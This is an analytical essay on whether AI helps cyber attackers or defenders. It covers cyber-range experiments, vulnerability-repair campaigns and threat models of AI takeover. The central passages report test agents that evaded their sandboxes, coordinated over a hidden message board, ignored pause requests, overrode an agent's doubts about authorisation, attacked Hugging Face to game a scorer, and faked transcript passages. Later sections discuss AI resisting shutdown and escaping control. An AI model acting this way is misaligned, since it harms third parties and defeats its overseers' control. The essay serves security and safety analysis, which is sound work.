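*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares one defender with many more directly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a Claude Opus 4.6 attacker in two practice networks for an hour at a time, first with no defence and then with three arrangements of defenders. One arrangement put a single defender on a machine that seemed to lie on an important path. Another put a separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them. The third gave one central defender full control of the network. The table shows the results with defenders that also ran on Opus 4.6.

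| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines | Defenders' cost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 |
| One defender per machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One central defender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

The lone defender on the small network secured its own web server within five minutes, so the attacker went through a second server with the same flaw. The larger network had ten such servers. Guarding one point works when every attack path crosses it, as with the hospital's records server, but these attackers had other paths.

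The central defender did as well as 30 separate ones for about a fiftieth of the price. Most of the work here was applying the same precautions to every machine, so extra defenders mainly repeated one another's reasoning. But an attacker that took over the central defender would control every machine, while one that took over a separate defender might gain only a single machine.

On the larger network, both successful arrangements protected the flags by blocking traffic so completely that nobody could reach the servers. The 30 separate defenders ran on the same model and made the same mistake without coordinating. This was a failed defence by the standard of the 2025 matches, and a hospital that did it would have to send patients elsewhere. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted only captured flags, so their 100% success rate doesn't reflect the loss of access to the servers. *BlueSTAR* introduces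 a fairer measure that also counts the damage defenders do, weighted by what the organisation most needs to keep running.

The researchers then moved to two smaller but more complex networks, in exercises from a company that trains military and government security teams. The defenders had administrators' passwords, a full plan of the network and a 30-minute head start. The attacker, again running on Opus 4.6, had to explore the network without this help.

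In an exercise based on a technology company, an attacker took over 11 of the 13 discovered machines in about four hours when the network was undefended. When a team of Opus 4.6 defenders that could message one another protected the network, the attack took 12 hours and reached only six machines. The attacker still gained control of the company's user accounts. The defenders had changed the passwords on those accounts but left the factory password on the system that recorded security events. The attacker logged in to that system, found the commands the defenders had used to change the passwords, and read the new ones.

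The researchers repeated the exercise with defenders running on alias2-mini, a smaller model. It spawned 66 agents in parallel, which detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the Opus team. But they changed no passwords. After four hours, one of them altered the login settings on the defenders' own computer and permanently locked them all out. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defence. Having many defenders and detecting the attacker sooner didn't help, because the defenders didn't close the path the attacker was using.

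The second exercise joined a healthcare provider to a government agency, and the defenders lost no machines with either model. The Opus team detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for six more hours to get round the block and failed. The smaller model's defenders put their firewall rules on their own computer and watched the wrong part of the network, but the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which stopped the attacker.

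The undefended result makes these successes look more impressive than they are. Without defenders, the attacker took 16 machines, but only after about 48 hours over five sessions. The defended runs lasted about seven and five hours, and one undefended session of about ten hours had also reached only three machines. The researchers ran each combination of defender and exercise once. They add that the attacker was noisy despite being told to be stealthy, so the results probably overstate how easily defenders would detect a careful one. Still, this attacker changed its methods when blocked, unlike the fixed attackers in CAGE Challenge 4.

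The attacker also turned the defenders' monitoring systems to its own purposes in three of the four main attack experiments. In another run, the attacker and the defender shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions there, including the administrators' passwords. It used these to bypass everything the defender had done. The researchers had to put the two sides on separate machines before they could continue.

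## What does the record of real attacks and repairs show?

Outside an experiment, nobody can stop an attack and move the two sides onto separate machines. Defenders of real software also depend on one another to find a flaw, check that it is real, report it, write a patch and install it on every affected machine. Attackers can use the flaw until the last machine has the patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster and cheaper, but people still do most of the other steps.

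### Finding the flaws

The clearest measure of how well AI systems find software flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, so they knew how many there were. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest competition to date for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws.

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43, which is 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of all 63, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

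DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one success, which could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, including several teams' work on the same code. That comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, which is still well within the range of bounties that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. DARPA puts those bounties at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

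The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA then offered bonuses for work on important open-source software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. We can't calculate a detection rate comparable to the 86% for these real flaws, because nobody knows how many the systems missed. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review.

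The campaigns of 2026 were much larger. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws before attackers have a similar model. After a month, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

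Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May, reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 91% were real, but rated only 62% as high or critical. One real flaw, in an encryption library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate a customer's browser uses to check that it has reached the right bank.

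### From report to repair

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's other claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The table shows how many flaws he counted at each stage.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of the row above |
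|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 26,153 | – |
| Entered in the ledger | 2,736 | 10% |
| Sent to the software's maintainers | 2,545 | 93% |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 | 8% |

Anthropic's own dashboard shows 421 fixes, which would be 17% of the flaws it sent to maintainers. Garrity could not reconcile this count with the other, lower figure. Even by the dashboard's count, about 1,900 reported flaws were still open. At a rate of 421 fixes every five months, maintainers would need nearly two years to clear them, even if Anthropic sent no more.

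The share was similarly low in May, when maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before publishing a flaw, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period explains less after five months, although many of the reports may have been recent.

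Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and they already faced a flood of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If that average counts only patched flaws, it leaves out the slowest cases, which are still unpatched.

False and exaggerated reports take up maintainers' time too. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was a bug that didn't affect security, and one was a real vulnerability. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

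The ledger lists 247 withdrawn or duplicate reports, just under 10% of those sent, which so far fits Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings are real. The withdrawn or duplicate share will grow if maintainers reject some of the reports still open. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim because the ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixes. That comparison is too harsh, since withdrawing a false report takes much less work than fixing a real flaw.

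Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers fixed about 20 a week, by the higher count. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code directly, whereas an outside finder has to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were. But it suggests that AI speeds up repair when one organisation controls both the search and the code, and that otherwise faster discovery only adds to the maintainers' backlog.

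### How long a flaw stays open

The patch window is the time from when attackers can use a vulnerability until it is repaired on the systems at risk. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. Anthropic's ledger tracks each flaw only until the fix, so it doesn't show how many users are protected.

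Dates are available for a few flaws from the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how its test agents repeatedly escaped their sandboxes through a server that supplied software packages. Each window below runs from the day the agents first exploited a flaw to the day defenders closed it.

| Weakness | First used | Closed | Window |
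|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a way out to the internet | May 26 | July 5 or 6 | About 40 days |
| OpenAI: control of the package server | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days |
| OpenAI: another way out to the internet | July 8 | July 20 | 12 days |
| Hugging Face: flaws in processing datasets | July 11 | By July 16 | At most 5 days |

The software's makers did not know about several of these flaws, so defenders had no patch to install. The windows mostly measure how long the defenders took to notice the agents and react. After the repairs of early July, OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and agents had found another way out by July 8. Some of them ran on a model that had trained while the earlier route was open, which may have helped them find the new one.

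On July 19, agents also discovered that one of OpenAI's machines ran a version of Linux with a recently announced vulnerability. They downloaded an exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. They did this during the patch window, the time between a flaw's announcement and the installation of a fix, at a company with far more resources than most. A hospital that has to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve each update would probably take longer to install a fix.

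The human work between finding a flaw and finishing the patch is the slowest stage that anyone has measured. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and nine tenths of its models' findings had not cleared it after five months. Faster review alone wouldn't help much, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Installing patches may take even longer for hospital equipment, but the repair campaigns don't measure installation.

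### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

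Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some guessed that Hugging Face might have material about the test. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its servers and copied some private data and code. The only customer-facing data they reached were five datasets with solutions to this test and a related one, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

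OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving well before this. In late May, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package server. They repaired it, but the response leaders didn't realise that the agents had a message board, and the tests soon resumed. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

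OpenAI noticed warning signs three times before the attack on Hugging Face began, but each time its response either left the agents running or let the tests restart. Bejtlich argued that a defender needs to notice an intruder only once, but detection helps only if the person who sees the signal can recognise what it means and has the authority to stop the attack.

Hugging Face's own AI detected the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21 and said that Hugging Face's staff and agents had already stopped the activity on their systems when the two companies made contact. OpenAI's own decisive alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face published news of the attack.

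The agents' thousands of failed attempts helped hide the path that succeeded, according to Hugging Face's later account, which Constellation Research quotes. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used language models to analyze the actions and reconstructed the attack in hours.

Hugging Face had first tried commercial models for this work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands from the logs, and the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. According to Fortune, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving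 the company.

Filters meant to stop attackers delayed a defender, while the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against such filters, but advises other defenders to test a suitable model and have it ready before an attack. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, and Anthropic has a similar programme. Organisations benefit most from these programmes if they join before they need the access.

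### One adversary or 1,200?

In the Hugging Face attack, many attackers faced a single defender, the reverse of what many arguments about defence assume. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and 700 of those agents joined the attack.

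The agents organised themselves. One posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined. They divided up the work and developed rules for telling each other to wait or stop. One agent became a leading coordinator and, while active, issued about a tenth of all assignments. Investigators examined the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others.

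OpenAI nevertheless describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. One hesitated because it thought running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, until another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A large group of attackers has much the same coordination problems as the drone defenders that chose the same intruder.

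Besides sharing a plan, most of the agents in the group ran on the same model, and many had the same reason to cheat because they had been given tasks they couldn't solve. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer for the test worked. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly thought the scorer would check how they got them, so the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. Deterrence is unlikely to work on attackers that misjudge what they stand to gain.

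A collective is also harder to evict than a single intruder. In Lohn's formulas, a detected attacker has to start again from the first layer. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found stolen keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server, and used them to regain administrator access and continue from where the earlier agents had stopped. To force attackers back to the beginning, defenders have to remove the intruders, cancel everything they stole and delete everything they stored.

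The agents' message board was also a weakness. OpenAI accidentally erased it when rebuilding the package server in early July, and the agents had to set up a new one. On July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. If hundreds of attackers depend on one channel, losing it disrupts all of them at once. Defenders may therefore find a group of attackers more easily by watching for unexpected communication than by searching for each member.

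The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They say their data missed a small part of the activity. They also say the agents had faked small passages in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so a defender who reconstructs an attack from logs can't assume the logs are true.

### A head start of a few months

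Anthropic justifies Project Glasswing by arguing that abilities like Mythos Preview's will soon spread, perhaps to people who won't use them safely. Until then, selected defenders can look for flaws with a stronger model than most attackers have. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Few of these are likely to be hospitals, but hospitals can benefit when their suppliers find and repair flaws.

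The length of this head start depends on how soon attackers can get a comparable model without restrictions. Companies can monitor and block people who use a model through their service, but not people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Those users can often remove the model's built-in refusals too. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the strongest closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

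AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the strongest when it came out, so its lag on long attacks is more than seven months. AISI treats the long-attack results as weaker evidence because it has only a few practice networks.

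The shortest head start, four months, is less time than the usual disclosure process can take. If a maintainer patches a flaw on day 89 and the finder waits another 45 days before publishing it, users have until day 134, or nearly four and a half months, to install the patch. That timeline assumes the flaw reaches the maintainer immediately, but in Project Glasswing, about nine tenths of the findings hadn't reached a maintainer after five months.

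The head start could be longer for the strongest models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large improvement it saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a later British and American test, reported by The Decoder, the open-weight model Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without refusing.

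Attackers will also pay less once the models are available. At the prices AISI used, one attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with the DeepSeek model, though each wouldn't get as far.

In July, the attackers had the head start. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had never released, while the investigators worked with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read logs after the attack, but that doesn't show it could have stopped the attack in progress. Restricting access to a strong model keeps outside attackers from using it, but gives defenders no advantage over the model itself if it escapes control.

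### Are the defenders gaining?

Companies that can search and repair their own software have probably gained. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes and the 2,100 patches by Anthropic's customers are finished repairs, and Anthropic reports that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual. Each of these repairs removes a flaw that an attacker might have found, though more patches don't prove that fewer attacks succeed.

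AI has found thousands of flaws that nobody has repaired, and they are the main evidence for the claim that defenders are losing. But the flaws existed before AI found them, so a long list doesn't by itself make anyone less safe. The danger grows if attackers can find the same flaws or steal the list. Other people evidently can find some of them, since maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Open-source projects now know more about their flaws, but they could end up worse off if attackers get similar models before the repairs are finished.

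Outsiders can't check most of these claims, and the companies that announce large numbers of discoveries sell the models that made them. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but this means that slow repairs also delay independent checks.

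The record of attacks leaves out even more. A stopped attack may never become news, though Anthropic mentions a bank that used Mythos Preview to help prevent a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. An attack that nobody notices doesn't appear in the record, which makes defenders look more successful than they are. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face published what it knew and the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen passwords. OpenAI's review then showed that agents had also entered accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI began notifying the services' owners, which a criminal group would have had no reason to do.

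## What if the adversary is more capable, or one failure cannot be undone?

Hugging Face lost some private data in July 2026, but it stayed in business, repaired the flaws and told other defenders what it had learned. People who think defenders could lose for good worry about two harder cases. The adversary could be more capable than any defender, or a single attack could do so much damage that nobody can repair it or use the lesson.

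### Preparing before the adversary exists

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a well-prepared world could withstand even a hostile superintelligent agent, meaning an agent far better than people at nearly every mental task. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing a spacecraft. Together, these services could surpass people at almost everything, including AI research, before anyone builds a single agent with the same range. People could then use the services to prepare for such an agent.

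Much of his argument depends on what counts as a "superpower". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that an AI system might gain superpowers in hacking, persuasion or strategy, but by his definition an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent that could break into any of today's computers would therefore have no superpower in a world where defenders were just as good at finding and fixing security flaws.

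Drexler's preparations begin with a design contest in which some services invent attacks and others invent defences. The simulations would give attackers the benefit of the doubt about what is possible, but give defenders far greater resources, because Drexler thinks a civilisation that feared for its survival could provide them. The world would then build the winning defences before any hostile agent appeared. It would also watch untrusted actors closely enough to establish an upper limit on their physical capabilities, and intervene if they became dangerous. Drexler adds that none of this requires trusting an agent to run the world, because the security services would carry out only limited tasks.

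The plan works only if the services become superhuman before a hostile agent does and nobody obstructs the preparations. Drexler grants that automated AI research could open a wide gap between the leading developer and the next. If a hostile agent came from the leading developer, it might have superpowers after all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a small lead of this kind.

The plan also needs political consent. A hospital would have to let a security service inspect its laboratories, and rival governments would have to let one inspect their armies. Drexler, who calls his account an abstract sketch, wants the services to be impartial and purely defensive, but he doesn't specify who would control them or under what law.

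### Would the services stay ahead?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman agent. But he doubts that services can be both safe and competitive, because they get harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can match a unified agent.

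Some work is hard to divide. To write his reply to Drexler, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how several services would share that task. One service could direct the others, but it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the agent that the services were supposed to make unnecessary.

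Ngo expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because they would be more efficient internally and would try harder to improve themselves. A large lead doesn't last against a rival that keeps growing faster. If the defenders start with 99 times the adversary's resources, but the adversary gains on them by 10% a year, it catches up in about 48 years. Drexler's defenders would have to use their lead to stop the adversary from growing, which is one purpose of the surveillance. Ngo thinks people shouldn't rely on global coordination to prevent unified agents, because people are generally bad at it.

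*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A commenter's claim that AI is trending towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity may go too far, since many of OpenAI's agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face. But if most services are versions of a few models, there are fewer independent systems to check one another than Drexler supposed, and an adversary built on the same model may know their weaknesses.

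### Defenders who may not act

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs (AI systems with general abilities) would fail to protect the world from bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even capable defenders enough to give them the powers they need. Some threats may also be impossible to stop once a bad AGI exists, so the defenders would have to prevent anyone from creating one.

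AI defenders respond more slowly when people don't trust them to act alone. Suppose that an AI defender detects an intruder in a hospital's network but must wait an hour for a person to approve its response. An intruder that needs an hour to break each layer of defence can break one layer during the wait, while an intruder that needs 3.6 seconds can break 1,000. An approval rule that does little harm against human attackers can therefore be disastrous against fast ones, although a hospital that drops the rule has to accept its defender's mistakes.

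Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. He sees three possible solutions, all extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI. They could use friendly AGIs that don't let people correct them or switch them off. Or they could build an enormous defensive system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, if enough of the world survived to build it. He considers all three unlikely, partly because responsible people are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively. The second option would speed up the defenders' response because no person would have to approve it, but it resembles the protector robots that Russell found terrifying in 2019.

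The law may also restrain defenders. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, analyse a world with several AI systems powerful enough to take control of it. A defensive system that obeys its owners has to stay within the law because they are liable for what it does, whereas a hostile system can steal money, spread to other people's servers and blackmail officials. Barten and Martin suggest that LeCun's "good AI" may therefore not be allowed to stop the "bad AI".

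Defenders differ in their legal powers. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little outside them. Police can act more widely, but only within their own country and after someone has broken a law. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but usually not against its own citizens. A secret service has more freedom, though other countries may retaliate if they discover its operations. An AI system that took over the functions of a government would have the widest powers, and would also be the most dangerous to the public if it were misaligned.

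Hugging Face faced the first of these limits. It could remove the intruders from its own servers, but it had no right to enter OpenAI's computers and switch off the agents there. Barten and Martin point out that obeying the law also has advantages. A lawful defender can raise money openly, call on the authorities and expect the public to believe its warnings, as happened when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared what they knew. Governments could give defenders wider powers, but those powers could threaten people.

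### Can a majority copy its enemy?

If most of the world's AI systems are on the defenders' side, their numbers might make up for these handicaps. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He assumes that for any strategy the AI systems could use to gain influence over the future, a group of humans with 1% of the resources could use a similar strategy and gain about as much. If the humans form 99 such groups, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI systems, so humans should keep about 99% of the total.

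The name comes from proofs about games in which one player can adopt a strategy meant for the other. If a hostile AI system makes money by trading shares, for example, a friendly one can trade in the same way and pay the profits to its human owners. Copying works for a majority but not always for a minority, because some strategies depend on finding many allies with the same values.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists 11 ways it could fail. The most important is that people might know how to build powerful AI systems but not how to make them pursue human goals. Humans then couldn't copy any strategy that required such a system. Several of the other failures matter directly to defenders:

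- Humans need food, clean air and protection from disease, so a machine that needs none of these can threaten to release a plague.
- An attacker can persuade the humans whom a friendly AI system obeys, without having to defeat the system itself.
- A minority that doesn't mind destroying the world can demand half of it as the price of leaving it intact.
- A minority whose members agree on a simple goal may coordinate better than 99 groups of quarrelling humans.

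People also want to spend resources on living well. If the humans invest only a tenth of their 99% in long-term influence while the AI systems invest all of their 1%, the AI systems make about 9% of the total investment (1 part in 10.9). The majority could win back some of that share, for instance by taxing those who save.

Wei Dai objected in the discussion below the essay that people might be unable to copy a strategy because they can't understand it. An AI system that defers to its owners' judgement would then inherit their mistakes, and hostile systems could exploit these. Christiano answered that the friendly systems people use should know as much as the hostile ones about which resources are worth having, so the owners would only need to want to keep control of them. His answer therefore depends mostly on building AI systems that reliably do what people want.

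Another reply questioned how humans would come to hold 99%, since a world that had failed to align its AI systems would probably have given those systems most of its resources. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than humans could come to outnumber them and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together.

Copying is also a poor way to stop an attack. If a hostile system releases a plague, a friendly one gains nothing by releasing another. Christiano answers that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can prevent the minority from doing harm. That is probably right when the majority can see what the minority is doing and has time to act. But the defenders then have to find a way to stop every dangerous attack, which is the problem strategy-stealing seemed to avoid.

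### An adversary that is ahead

We can test LeCun's premise of equal resources using the race from Majumdar and Chavan's model. If both sides search equally hard and equally well, the attacker finds, on average, half of the flaws before the defenders do. If the defenders do 99% of the searching, that share falls to 1%. But if there are 100 flaws and either side would eventually find them all, the attacker still has a 63% chance of being first to at least one. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defenders would have to search about 10,000 times as much as the attacker.

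This test is harsh because it leaves out layers of defence, but even layers may not be enough if the attacker is ahead. An attacker that searches nine times as effectively as the defenders finds 90% of the flaws first. If there are three layers with one flaw each, and the attacker must find all three flaws before the defenders do, it succeeds 73% of the time, compared with about 12% when both sides search equally well.

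More computing power can make up for a slow defender, but not always for a less capable one. If some flaws are too subtle for the defenders' model to recognise, 1,000 more copies may miss them too. The hospital then needs protection that doesn't depend on understanding the attack, such as its fixed limit on outgoing records or a connection that physically carries data in only one direction. But a more capable attacker is better at finding a way round these protections, perhaps by persuading the person who sets the limit.

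A general adversary can also choose the field of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that offsetting $1 of attack takes $5 of defence against computer attacks, $10 against physical attacks and $90 against engineered disease. If the defenders must divide their money before they see where the attack will come, they have to cover all three fields. That takes 105 times the attacker's budget, so even Christiano's 99 to 1 isn't enough. If they can move their money after seeing the attack, they need only 90 times the attacker's budget.

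If the two sides had equal budgets, as LeCun assumed, and all three fields were equally hard to defend, each dollar of defence would have to offset $3 of attack. With ten fields, it would have to offset $10. Specialisation may make defence cheaper in a particular field, but specialists are hard to move to another. Defenders could move a general AI system from guarding a hospital's network to helping design a vaccine, so generality may be worth more to them than LeCun allowed. Other resources, such as firewalls and vaccine factories, are much harder to move between fields.

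Barten and Martin reach a similar conclusion, which they call the "single domain theorem". If the attacker can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take control of the world, defences in every other field make no difference. This is true almost by definition, but whether any such field exists is an open question. A stolen password is plainly not enough, but Barten and Martin think an extremely deadly biological weapon might be.

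### A loss that happens only once

If a successful attack is irreversible, the defenders need to know how the risk adds up over time. A constant risk of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving 100 years, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. If the risk instead falls steadily, halving every ten years, the total stays limited. With a starting risk of r a year and a halving time of h years, the chance of surviving for ever is:

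e^(−rh/ln 2)

For r = 1% and h = 10, this is e^(−0.144), or about 87%. The table compares other cases.

| Starting risk per year | What happens to the risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays the same | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | Falls to a half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on | 79% | 0% |
| 1% | Halves every 50 years | 58% | 49% |
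| 1% | Halves every 10 years | 87% | 87% |
| 10% | Halves every 10 years | 24% | 24% |
| 10% | Halves every year | 87% | 87% |

Because only the product rh matters, defenders who start with ten times the risk can do just as well if they reduce it ten times faster. In the second row the risk keeps falling, but too slowly, and the chance of survival drops to about 50% after 10,000 years. A defender might reasonably be satisfied with that. A constant risk can also be tolerable if it is small enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. If the world ran that risk once a year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 230,000 years.

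Defenders who only keep up with their attackers hold the risk constant, which makes eventual loss certain. Suppose attempts double every year and each independent layer of defence fails half the time. The defenders then need ten new layers per decade to keep the risk at 1% a year. Adding eleven per decade instead would halve the risk every ten years and give them an 87% chance of surviving for ever.

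A common-mode failure would spoil this result, because extra layers don't make it less likely. If such a failure adds a constant 0.1% a year to a risk that otherwise starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance of surviving 100 years falls from 87% to 78%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years falls to 32%. Over a long period, the small constant risk matters more than the initially larger risk that the defenders are steadily reducing.

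Irreversible failures also prevent the usual way of learning, which is to fix whatever weakness the last break-in or crash exposed. In a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains how they contrast AI with space travel. A space agency that fails to land a spacecraft can spend hundreds of millions of dollars and try again, but they think failing to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

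Hendrycks and his co-authors make the same argument about AI systems that design their successors without human help. If people lose control of that process, they can't go back to a safer version, so there may be "only one chance to get this right". They also can't safely rehearse the later stages at full scale. Drexler's simulated contests are meant to provide this practice, but defenders can learn only about the attacks that somebody thinks to include. KataGo played millions of games against itself without learning to defend against the ring.

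Defenders may still get some warning. Barten and Martin describe a "blitz" by an early AI system that isn't yet capable enough to be sure of winning but expects its developers to replace it soon. In Russell's coffee problem, a robot that is certain to be switched off gains by pressing the button if it has any chance of success, so deterrence fails. But a blitz would probably fail, and the defenders could learn from it. They would have no failed attack to learn from if the system could wait until it was stronger.

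### Computers, disease and physical attack

The yearly risk of an irreversible failure depends on how often attacks succeed and how often a success is irreversible. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 serious computer attacks succeed every year and one in ten million is irreversible, while an engineered epidemic happens once a century and one in ten is irreversible. The computer attacks then add 0.01% a year to the risk, and the epidemics add 0.1%, ten times as much. Success against frequent attacks is therefore weak evidence about the risk from rare ones.

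The table combines Barten and Martin's estimates of the current balance with what Hendrycks and colleagues report about repair. The last row is a rough judgement.

| | Computer attack | Engineered disease | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current balance | Moderately favours attackers | Strongly favours attackers | Depends on the circumstances |
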